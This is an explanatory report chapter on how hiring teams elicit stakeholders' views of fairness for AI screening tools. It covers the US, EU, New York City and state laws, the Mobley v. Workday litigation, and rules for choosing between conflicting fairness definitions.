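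Interviews take time, and a handful of them can't tell a team how common an opinion is. Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, designed a survey for this purpose. They wrote 12 statements that express the principles behind six definitions of fairness, so that people could agree or disagree without seeing a formula. A statement for equal opportunity might read "Someone who can do the job should have the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to." (This wording is invented.)

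Five of the six definitions correspond to ones in the previous section: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false-positive rates, predictive parity and individual fairness. The sixth, fairness through unawareness, bars a tool from using sensitive attributes such as gender in its decisions.

The 51 respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes and equalising error rates between groups. They disagreed about demographic parity when the groups differ in how many members are qualified. Burda and van Otterloo used an example dataset to show that popular definitions of fairness can conflict in practice. They also turned the respondents' preferences into a recommended set of requirements for their hiring scenario.

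The two popular answers are hard to combine. A tool can ignore gender, but nobody can check whether it makes mistakes about men and women at the same rate without knowing applicants' gender. If the error rates differ, the team may need to use gender to correct them. The team should ask respondents who want gender left out whether they mean that the recruiter shouldn't see it, that the model shouldn't use it or that the employer shouldn't hold it at all, because only the last would rule out testing the error rates.

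With 51 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a result near 50%. A sample that small can reveal broad support, but it can't reliably rank two definitions with similar support. The survey is more useful as a method that a team can repeat with its own applicants and recruiters than as evidence of what people in general think.

Respondents can also agree with statements that no tool could satisfy together. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by asking people to choose between or rate invented options that differ in several features at once, then using their answers to estimate how much each feature matters to them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) applies this method to procedures in AI hiring. A team could use it to learn whether applicants would accept a less accurate tool in return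 for a chance to appeal, but it would learn nothing about features it hadn't thought to vary.

### How wording shifts the answers

Sarkar and Liem (2024), in *It's the most fair thing to do*, took more care over wording than most. They interviewed 17 professionals in the Netherlands who worked on hiring or diversity, for about 75 minutes each. They showed them sets of pictures of applicants for a traditionally male job, each set illustrating one of five definitions of fairness.

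While preparing the pictures, Sarkar and Liem changed several things that might have influenced the answers. They removed every mention of an algorithm so that feelings about software would not affect the answers. They replaced the "true outcome", a standard term in machine learning, with the judgement of a previous selection committee, because "true" would have implied that the committee was right. They also replaced "rejected" with a neutral marking, and green and red with blue and yellow.

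The change to the committee mattered. In the pictures for equal opportunity, the qualified people were those an earlier committee had chosen. Most participants rated this definition as unfair. They asked why the committee had chosen those people and worried that a tool would copy its bias. But in the survey by Burda and van Otterloo, equal opportunity was among the definitions with broad support. The two studies also had different participants, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, people can easily favour equal chances for "qualified" people in the abstract, then object when they learn who decided who was qualified. A team should describe the label it will really use, for example "people whom our recruiters rated 4 or 5 last year".

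Other reactions depended on the numbers in the example. Under demographic parity, the same share of the 70 men and of the 30 women went through, which left only nine women. Some participants accepted this as equal treatment, while one said it "feels really wrong". Several wanted a higher rate for women. They also asked about facts missing from the pictures, such as the make-up of the existing team and the type of job.

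Participants also changed their opinions when they rated the fairness of each definition again after seeing all five. They became somewhat milder towards equal opportunity and less positive about the two individual definitions, while some became more positive about demographic parity and others less. With 17 people these changes are only illustrative, but a team that collects a single rating could easily mistake a first impression for a settled view.

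Participants favoured the two individual definitions, which were individual fairness itself and a rule that the decision should stay the same if only the applicant's gender changes. They found it hard to disagree with these definitions but also hard to apply them. One said of individual fairness, "It's the most fair thing to do, but it doesn't make any sense". Two real applicants are never quite alike, and a researcher with 16 publications may have worked at a faster pace than that number suggests if she took maternity leave twice. Many participants also doubted that either definition would make their organisation more diverse. People may therefore rate a definition as fair without wanting their employer to adopt it.

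### Whether people understand what they choose

Fairness measures are easy to misread, and people don't always notice when they misread them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard called FairAware and tested it with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard covered a system that recommends vacancies to job seekers, using data on 10,000 invented candidates with known biases built in. Participants looked for the most disadvantaged group, weighted four fairness measures by their own priorities and investigated the cause of a bias.

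Most of them found the right group. But their median score on a test of how well they understood the measures and the dashboard was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People who felt that they understood tended to be those already familiar with the subject, not those who scored well. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

This suggests that lay people can help teams spot problems, but it is a reason for caution about having them choose the measures. A participant can use a slider to give a measure 60% of the weight without knowing what it counts, and the number will look as precise as an expert's. Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks to such tools before stakeholders make higher-stakes decisions. To check understanding of equal opportunity, a team could show participants two shortlists and ask in which one a qualified woman had the worse chance.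 It could then explain the measure again to those who answered incorrectly, and report preferences separately for those who passed.

### What job seekers complain about unprompted

Every study so far began with a researcher's question, so people could react only to what the researcher raised. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead examined posts on r/jobs, a Reddit forum with 1.6 million members where people discuss finding and leaving jobs. The researchers collected 388,108 posts from 2019 to 2023 and dropped those that users or moderators had removed, which left 216,441. They trained a language model on 1,000 hand-labelled posts, and it classified 28,567 posts as about fairness in hiring. Two researchers then read and coded posts until no new kinds of concern appeared, which took 870 posts.

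They found four themes:

- **Personal characteristics.** Besides age, gender and ethnicity, people blamed their appearance, their children or where they lived.
- **Interaction.** People feared that the design of a CV, the order of interviews or a decision to opt out of AI assessment had counted against them. One system did not list some applicants' universities.
- **Reading of qualifications.** Employers held employment gaps, weak references or an introverted personality against people, though these may say little about skill and may result from earlier mistreatment.
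- **Power.** Companies stopped replying or gave no reason for a rejection, and job sites kept promoting the same unsuitable vacancies.

Much of this is missing from the Jobindex map, and comparing selection rates would not reveal it, but a team can measure some of it directly. It can count the applicants who hear nothing within a set number of days after applying. For the missing universities, it can compare how many people educated in each country abandon the form at the university question. He and colleagues also propose measuring "input fairness" by examining who gets into the applicant pool, since a tool can treat all applicants equally even after a badly designed form has driven some people away.

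The posts also show conflicts between what job seekers want and employers' interests. Applicants want reasons for decisions, but a company may stay vague to keep its criteria flexible or avoid being sued. They also want employers to collect less data, while employers gather more to assess people thoroughly. Some want a person to consider their individual story, which is expensive when thousands apply.

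Forum posts are good evidence of what people worry about, but much weaker evidence of what happened to them. Someone who blames a rejection on their hairstyle usually can't know whether that was the reason. The themes also don't show how common each worry is. In addition, 44% of the original posts had been removed, perhaps including some that their writers found too revealing. A team should use such posts to draw up questions, then look for the answers in its own records.

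### What HR departments know about the measures

The people who buy and run hiring tools could connect job seekers' concerns with the engineers' measures, but many are not ready to. In *Practical Perspectives on Fairness In Technology-Aided Personnel Selection*, Müller, Dill and Mihaljevic (2025) found that HR practitioners knew little about fairness metrics and doubted them. More training would make the metrics more familiar, but it might not remove the doubts, because the professionals Sarkar and Liem interviewed understood most of the definitions well and still objected, often for good reasons.

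Vendors often don't make clear what they mean by fair. In HTW Berlin's *When technology aids in personnel selection*, Mihaljević explains that HR departments depend on sales meetings for information, and that even vendors find it difficult to check fairness. In *Understanding Algorithmic Fairness*, Knippschild (2026) analysed the websites of companies that sell software for analysing staff data and found that they acknowledge fairness but often don't define it or relate it to a specific setting. An HR manager could therefore buy a "fair" tool without either side having said what "fair" means. Before signing, the manager should ask which measure the vendor used, for which groups, and who decided which people in the test data were qualified.

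People working on the same project may define fairness differently. For *Making Fairness Work*, Knippschild, Riemer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 HR professionals, software developers and consultants, whose ideas of fairness depended on their role, their organisation and the people they dealt with. Knippschild and colleagues found both shared and conflicting interpretations, and concluded that no single approach will suit everyone. A developer therefore shouldn't write the fairness requirement alone and then ask HR to approve it.

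Knippschild also found that the HR professionals were not yet using such systems. Their concerns still matter because they affect whether an employer adopts a tool. But experience with a tool may change their views, so a team should interview them again after a few months of use.

### Who is missing

Rejected applicants are the hardest group to reach and often have the most to say. Employers told Sarkar and Liem that they could not track what happened to the people they rejected, partly because the GDPR prevents them from keeping applicants' data without consent. Jobindex recruited its job seekers from a panel of people who had agreed to hear from the agency, and such a panel is unlikely to include many who had given up on it. An employer can reach rejected applicants by asking for consent when people apply and having an outside researcher do the interviews.

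Employers are underrepresented too. Most companies Kaya and Bogers approached had no time or no interest. Of the five that took part, only two had fewer than 20 employees, and only two were private companies. Companies that agree to discuss fairness may also be more careful than those that decline. Agency staff provided some of the missing information by describing customers' requests, such as excluding people close to retirement or women with small children. Employers are unlikely to volunteer such requests in an interview about fairness, so a team should also talk to the agency staff who receive them.

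The measures are also hard for small firms to use. One of the Dutch professionals asked what would happen with only three applicants. If two are men, one is a woman and the firm interviews one person, the selection rates for men and women will be either 50% and 0% or 0% and 100%, and neither result shows whether the choice was fair. A vendor could combine results from many small customers, and each firm could check its criteria and give its reasons in writing.

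Earlier research also especially lacks the perspective of workers' representatives, according to *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (2025), which reports three focus group workshops with them. Researchers have paid more attention to job seekers and employees, but have not always given them a say. *Finding Algorithmic Fairness* (Knippschild, Boell and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, found that researchers mostly study employees to draw lessons for managers and developers.

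### Choosing a method

Since each way of asking has its own blind spots, a team should combine at least two that fail differently.

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Interviews | How common an opinion is, and anything people won't tell an interviewer who works for the company |
| Statements to rate | What people would give up to get what they agree with |
| Pictures or worked examples | Facts outside the example, such as who is already on the team |
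| A conjoint experiment | Features that the researchers did not vary |
| A dashboard with sliders | Concerns that none of its measures covers, and misunderstandings that look like preferences |
| Forum posts | People who don't post, and the real reason for a rejection |

For most teams, it makes sense to do interviews first and then a survey, because the survey can use statements people made in the interviews. Forum posts cost little to collect and help most at the start, when the team doesn't yet know what to ask.

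### A procedure for a team

The following steps would take a small team several weeks. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Choose the participants.** Interview at least eight people from each group, including rejected applicants and small employers. If a group can't be reached, write down who tried and how.
2. **Ask for incidents before definitions.** "Tell me about a time when hiring went wrong" doesn't push people towards individuals or groups. Ask what "fair" means only afterwards.
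3. **Pin down "qualified".** For one real vacancy, have each participant list the qualifications and say how a stranger could check them. Compare the lists before anyone discusses rates.
4. **Show a shortlist and the pool it came from.** Give half the participants this task before they define fairness. Use the label that the tool will really use, and say who assigned it.
5. **Translate the answers into measures and take them back.** Show two possible results with numbers, such as nine women out of 30 shortlisted people or 15 out of 30, and explain what else would change. Check that people have understood before recording which they prefer, and ask again a week later.
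6. **Survey more people.** Turn the main disagreements into statements and include some that conflict, so that respondents have to choose.
7. **Record the results by group.** Note how many people in each group held each view and what they would refuse to accept. At Jobindex, an average over all 40 participants would have given the agency's employees almost three times as much weight as the job seekers.

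## The legal rules that settle part of the specification

Discrimination law already settles part of a fairness specification. It lists the protected characteristics, forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment and requires employers to justify some unequal results. For example, a US employer could not lawfully add five points to women's scores, even if every applicant, recruiter and manager the team interviewed agreed to it. The law rarely settles which error rates should be equal, or how close they have to be.

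### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule applied to everyone excludes one group more than another and the employer can't justify it. Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) give the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it.

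Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US federal law on job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Suppose a warehouse job requires lifting a certain weight, and 60 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 100 female applicants can do it. The women's pass rate is a quarter of the men's, which gives an impact ratio of 0.25. Under Title VII, a rejected woman would first have to show that the lifting requirement causes the gap. The employer would then have to show that the requirement relates to the job and that the business needs it. Even then, she could win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, such as a trolley.

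EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The EU directives set no numerical threshold for that disadvantage. In both legal systems, an employer can be liable for unequal results that nobody intended.

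Lowering the pass mark to 60 pounds for women only would improve the warehouse's ratio, but it would be disparate treatment. Title VII forbids adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers could argue about whether a model's match score is such a test, but a team would be rash to rely on winning that argument. The prohibition also rules out, or at least makes very risky, using separate cutoffs to equalise error rates between groups. The team may still use data on sex to measure those error rates, since measuring them doesn't change anyone's result.

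An employer also cannot discard results just because it dislikes them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had done well. It held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact, not just fear of a lawsuit.

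The safest solution is to change the criterion for everyone before using it. If the warehouse's heaviest box weighs 40 pounds, the employer can require everyone to lift 40 pounds. Perhaps 95 of the men and 70 of the women would pass, a ratio of 0.74, which is still below 0.8. But the employer can now show that the job requires lifting that much.

EU law is slightly more permissive. Where women are under-represented, the Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman to an equally qualified man, as long as the preference is not automatic and someone considers each candidate's circumstances. A scoring model that gives women a fixed bonus would not meet that condition.

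### What the four-fifths rule can show

The four-fifths rule originated with a panel that advised California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which they generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule helps officials decide which employers to examine, but it has never had the force of a statute. One of the four agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces federal law on job discrimination. The EEOC (2026) explains that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, records and reports.

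An employer can pass the four-fifths test and still lose in court, partly because the test ignores how many people applied. Suppose a tool selects 20% of 10,000 men and 17% of 10,000 women for interview. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 20 million times, and 300 more women would have been interviewed at the men's rate. Under the Guidelines, such smaller differences can still count as adverse impact. Conversely, a firm that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails the test with a ratio of 0.6, although one different decision in each group would have made the rates equal.

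A selection process can also have a good overall ratio even though one of its steps rejects a group disproportionately. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final result was no defence against a claim about the test, because the people who failed it had lost their chance of promotion. A team therefore has to calculate each group's selection rate at every step that removes people.

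Combining data from several employers causes a similar problem. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found a tool can pass an overall bias audit while still screening out particular groups. For example, one employer might use a tool to select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Their combined ratio of selection rates is 1.0, but each employer's own ratio is 0.6.

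The Guidelines don't cover age discrimination, and they may soon lose much of their text. According to National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, without affecting how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers should still calculate the ratio, because New York City requires it and an applicant's expert witness will probably calculate it too.

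### The federal retreat

The planned rescission is part of a wider withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EEOC first removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website on 27 January 2025, and that in April Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to Epstein Becker Green, the EEOC also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact.

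On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The concern is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to even them out. According to Ogletree Deakins, the Office wants plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

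The concern has some basis, since hiring by race would be the quickest way to improve a ratio. But an employer can also improve it by dropping a criterion the job doesn't need, as the warehouse did, without considering anyone's race or sex in individual decisions.

The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable, though defendants will probably borrow its arguments. A lawyer told SHRM, an association of HR professionals, that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. A team that deletes its impact tests because the EEOC has lost interest in such claims could still face a lawsuit from an applicant.

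Other changes make hiring targets riskier and could make data on workers' race and sex scarcer. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend a preference by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers give their workers' race and sex. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that state laws may still require such data, and quotes a lawyer who says the data can help employers defend themselves.

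### New York City and four states

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual because it prescribes a fairness calculation. Employers who use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have it independently audited for bias every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, but rejected applicants would then have useful evidence for a claim under another law.

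Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so thirty days could cost an employer up to $44,000. But in December 2025 the state comptroller found that enforcement had been "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had misrouted complaints and checked published audits only superficially. The responsible department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so employers can't assume that enforcement will stay weak.

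The states have mostly extended their general discrimination laws to AI:

- **California** has had regulations in force since 1 October 2025 that apply its employment discrimination law to automated decisions. They cover vendors who act on an employer's behalf, and they require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Whether a company tested for bias can affect a claim or its defence.
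- **Illinois** has prohibited AI use with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since 1 January 2026. Employers must also disclose that they use AI for such decisions, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
- **Connecticut** has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. Mills explains that the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing but does not have to. Fuller disclosure duties follow on 1 October 2027.
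- **Colorado** replaced its 2024 AI Act with a new law, SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026. Mills describes it as requiring "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That phrase comes from the 2024 act, so a team should check the new text before basing a requirement on it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. EU discrimination law, the GDPR and the ban on inferring emotions at work apply in the meantime.

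Vendors will have most of the duties. Irigoyen and colleagues list several, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and a quality management system. Risk management has to continue throughout the system's life and cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, if recruiters tend to reject people based on a score meant for sorting applications, the vendor would have to assess that risk. The vendor must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool.

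Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also inform workers' representatives before using the tool, and inform the applicants it helps assess. An employer can also become subject to the vendor's duties, for instance by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs when its maker did not intend it for hiring.

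None of these duties sets a fairness threshold. Vendors must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and the Act permits them to process sensitive data for this purpose under strict safeguards. But they can choose which fairness measures to use, so an auditor should ask why the vendor chose its measure as well as whether the tool met it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

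The leading US case on AI in hiring concerns the software vendor's responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. HR Dive reports that some rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automated. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

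Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because the plaintiff had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but she allowed him to amend it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), he then argued that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. On 12 July 2024, Lin let the agent theory and the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

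On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide age-discrimination collective, a group of people who each choose to join a shared lawsuit. It covers applicants aged 40 and over since 24 September 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that this stage requires little more than plausible allegations, and that its only consequence is that other applicants receive notice of the case. Lin has not found that the software discriminates. The case could involve a huge number of people, since filings refer to about 1.1 billion applications. (Chang says that Workday's software processed these applications, whereas Sellers says that employers used it to reject them.)

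In July 2025 Lin added two features, Spotlight and Fetch, from a company Workday had bought. Workday also argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The court disagreed, and Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that those claims went ahead in March 2026. If a higher court sided with Workday on this point, the age collective would lose its legal basis.

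On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, including claims by people living outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also kept a claim that the software treated signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. She removed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and one about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

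Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposed broader classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In the other, it asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case does not include it. A hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027.

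Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that a fast or unexplained rejection came from the AI. But people joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts can't show whether the features made rejection more likely for older applicants in general. Testing that would require the ages and scores of both successful and rejected applicants.

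### Whether the vendor or the employer owns a requirement

An employer can't transfer its responsibility by buying software. Lin wrote that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions" to a third party (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). If the agent theory succeeds, the vendor will also be liable.

Chang proposes deciding whether a vendor is an agent by how much its software influences the hiring decision. A searchable database that scores nobody has no influence, while a tool that rejects people before a recruiter sees them has a great deal. Recommendations fall between these, and their influence depends on how recruiters use them. Candidate Skills Match, one of the Workday tools at issue, rates applicants from "strong" to "low". If recruiters opened only 3 of 400 applications rated "low", that rating would in practice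 be a rejection.

An agent in law usually acts under someone else's control, so it is hard to call a vendor the employer's agent when the employer cannot see inside the vendor's model. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, and that employers have it because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Workday relies on much the same facts to argue that its customers make the decisions. Chang makes a good case that both vendor and employer can be responsible, but so far this theory depends mainly on preliminary rulings by one trial judge and on California's regulations.

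A team can divide the work before the outcome is known. Only the vendor can change the model and compare scores across customers. The employer chooses the criteria and cutoffs, and knows whom recruiters interview. The vendor should therefore be responsible for ensuring that scores do not disadvantage a group without a job-related reason, and the employer for meeting the requirements on how recruiters use those scores. Each needs data from the other, so they should specify in the contract what they will share and how often.

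Contracts can also require one company to cover the other's legal costs, as Chang notes, but this does not give an applicant a fair assessment. Test results are more useful to a team trying to prevent harm, but a buyer may not be able to get them later. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A buyer should ask for separate tests that the vendor agrees in advance to disclose.

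### From rules to requirements

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The sample sizes and intervals without a legal source are suggestions.

| Rule | Task | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment; direct discrimination | Avoid | When a tester changes only the recorded race, sex or age in 500 applications, no score or cutoff changes |
| Disparate impact; indirect discrimination | Measure | Each month, the employer calculates selection rates by group at every step, with a test of statistical significance |
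| Disparate impact; indirect discrimination | Keep | For each criterion, the employer has evidence that the job needs it and a record of the alternatives it considered |
| Uniform Guidelines, rescission planned | Keep | The employer retains selection records by race and sex, and checks the Guidelines and state law before stopping |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Measure | An independent auditor has calculated the required impact ratios within the past year |
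| New York City Local Law 144 | Disclose | The audit summary is online, and candidates get notice at least ten business days before the tool assesses them |
| California regulations | Keep | Data from the automated system remains available for four years |
| Illinois law | Disclose and avoid | The employer discloses its use of AI, and the tool does not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups |
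| Connecticut law | Keep and disclose | The employer keeps dated anti-bias tests now; from October 2027 it discloses the tool's purpose, name, data categories and assessment methods |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Check | A lawyer lists the new law's duties and start dates before anyone uses the tool there |
| EU AI Act, vendor, from 2 December 2027 | Measure and keep | The vendor tests for bias, updates its risk assessment and keeps the technical documentation for ten years |
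| EU AI Act, employer, from 2 December 2027 | Disclose and keep | The employer informs applicants and workers' representatives, and keeps logs for at least six months |
| Agent theory in *Mobley*, undecided | Measure | Each month, the employer tells the vendor how many people at each rating recruiters opened, interviewed and rejected |

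## Deciding between conflicting definitions of fairness

After excluding designs the law rules out, a team usually has several left, each of which looks fair by a different measure. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 50 of the 100 people in group A are qualified, as are 25 of the 100 in group B. The team could have three options. Option X keeps the current tool. Option Y drops a criterion the job doesn't need, which happens to bring in eight more people from B. Option Z adds a short test, which happens to remove ten people from A. Both changes apply to everyone, because separate cutoffs for each group would be unlawful or very risky in the US.

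| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, A / B | 46 / 29 | 46 / 37 | 36 / 29 |
| Qualified people found | 60 | 65 at best | 56 at best |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Detection rate, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 100% | 72% / 80% |
| Detection gap | 0 points | 20 points | 8 points |
| Interviews needed | 75 | 83 | 65 |

The detection rate, called the true-positive rate in the earlier tables, is the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists. The figures for Y assume that its eight extra people include all five qualified people from B whom the tool had missed. The figures for Z assume that the test removes A's six unqualified people and only four qualified ones. At worst, Y adds no qualified people, and Z loses ten qualified people and shortlists only 50.

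### Seven ways to decide

An employer can treat the law as a minimum and choose freely among the options that meet it. This assumes that the law already forbids every serious wrong and leaves only business decisions. The four-fifths rule isn't a legal minimum, but an employer that treated it as one would reject X and might choose Z to save on interviews. Under the law, the employer could try to justify X, although a rejected applicant from B could then point to Y as a less discriminatory alternative.

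If the team ranks its goals in strict order, it uses a lower one only to break ties, so no gain in a lower goal can make up for a loss in a higher one. That may be right for a rule against advertising jobs that don't exist, but it works badly with measurements, because a tiny difference in a higher goal can outweigh a large one in a lower goal. The team would choose X if equal detection came first. If the highest impact ratio came first, it would choose Z over Y for a ratio of 0.806 instead of 0.804, and give up nine qualified people.

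Minimum thresholds avoid this because an option only has to do well enough on each goal. The team must be able to say what is enough and accept that anything beyond it matters less. If the impact ratio must be at least 0.8 and the detection gap at most 10 points, only Z passes. If the tool must instead find at least 75% of the qualified people in each group, Z fails and the other two pass. If the team requires a ratio of at least 0.8, a gap of at most 10 points and at least 60 qualified people, all three options fail.

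A limit on the gap can also penalise a team for doing better. If Y found only two of the five people the tool had missed, its gap would be 8 points and it would pass all three of those tests. Y fails because it finds all five, even though it shortlists the same number of people from A in both cases. A minimum detection rate for each group doesn't have this effect, so it is usually the better threshold.

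A weighted sum puts a price on every goal. For example:

score = *F* − *αG* + *βR*

*F* is the number of qualified people found, *G* is the detection gap in points, and *R* is the impact ratio in hundredths. The weights *α* and *β* set how many qualified people count as much as one point of *G* and one point of *R*, respectively.

| *α* | *β* | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 91.5 | 85 | 88.5 | X |
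| 0.5 | 1 | 123 | 135 | 133 | Y |
| 1 | 1 | 123 | 125 | 129 | Z |

The method assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a lack of another. Someone must also decide whether narrowing the gap by one point is worth one qualified person or half of one. Few people have an opinion on that, so a manager who favours one option can easily adjust the weights until it wins.

Another approach is to use different definitions at different stages of hiring. A team might want equal selection rates in advertising, where reaching one more person costs little, and equal detection rates in screening. At the shortlist, an employer who wants to consider many candidates would choose Y, because the interview can still correct a mistake. An employer who treats the shortlist as the main selection might prefer X. This approach works if each stage has its own purpose and small gaps do not build up from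 one stage to the next, but such gaps often do build up. If B's selection rate is 90% of A's at each of three stages, the ratio for the whole process is 0.9³, or 0.73, so the team would also need a requirement for the whole process.

The parties can choose between definitions of fairness by voting. Burke, Voida and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice* that optimising one predefined measure poorly suits settings where several parties make competing claims about fairness. Social choice theory studies how to combine such claims into one decision. Using a vote means assuming that the right people can vote and that a majority may decide what a minority is owed.

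A vote may also produce no winner. Suppose A's applicants prefer X, then Y, then Z, because Y brings them more competition and Z removes some of them. B's applicants prefer Y, then Z, then X. The manager who pays for the interviews wants as few as possible, so prefers Z, then X, then Y. If each party has one vote, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the result. For instance, if X faces Y first, X wins and then loses to Z.

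Finally, a team can give priority to the people who would bear the worst harm. If the worst harm is the rejection of a qualified person, Y is the best option because it rejects 10 qualified people, compared with 15 under X and 19 under Z. This rule requires a way to compare harms, but the tool's data omits facts that affect their severity, such as whether a rejected applicant has been out of work for a year. The rule also sets no limit on what others must give up. Applied literally, it would require the employer to interview all 200 applicants to be sure of missing no qualified person.

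Reasonable rules therefore lead to different options from the same figures, and choosing a rule is a value judgement. For a hiring tool, a sensible combination is to comply with the law, set a minimum detection rate for each group, and find as many qualified people as the interview budget allows. With a minimum of 75% and a budget for 83 interviews, that means choosing Y. Someone who thinks unequal detection rates are worse than missing a few qualified people could reasonably disagree.

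The team should agree on its rule before it knows which option will win. Before agreeing, it can test the rule on invented cases to catch absurd results, such as Z winning by a thousandth.

### LinkedIn's default for engineers

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers can't know enough about a product's context to trade off one definition of fairness against another. LinkedIn therefore gives them a default, "equal AI treatment", and deals with unequal outcomes through a separate "product equity" strategy.

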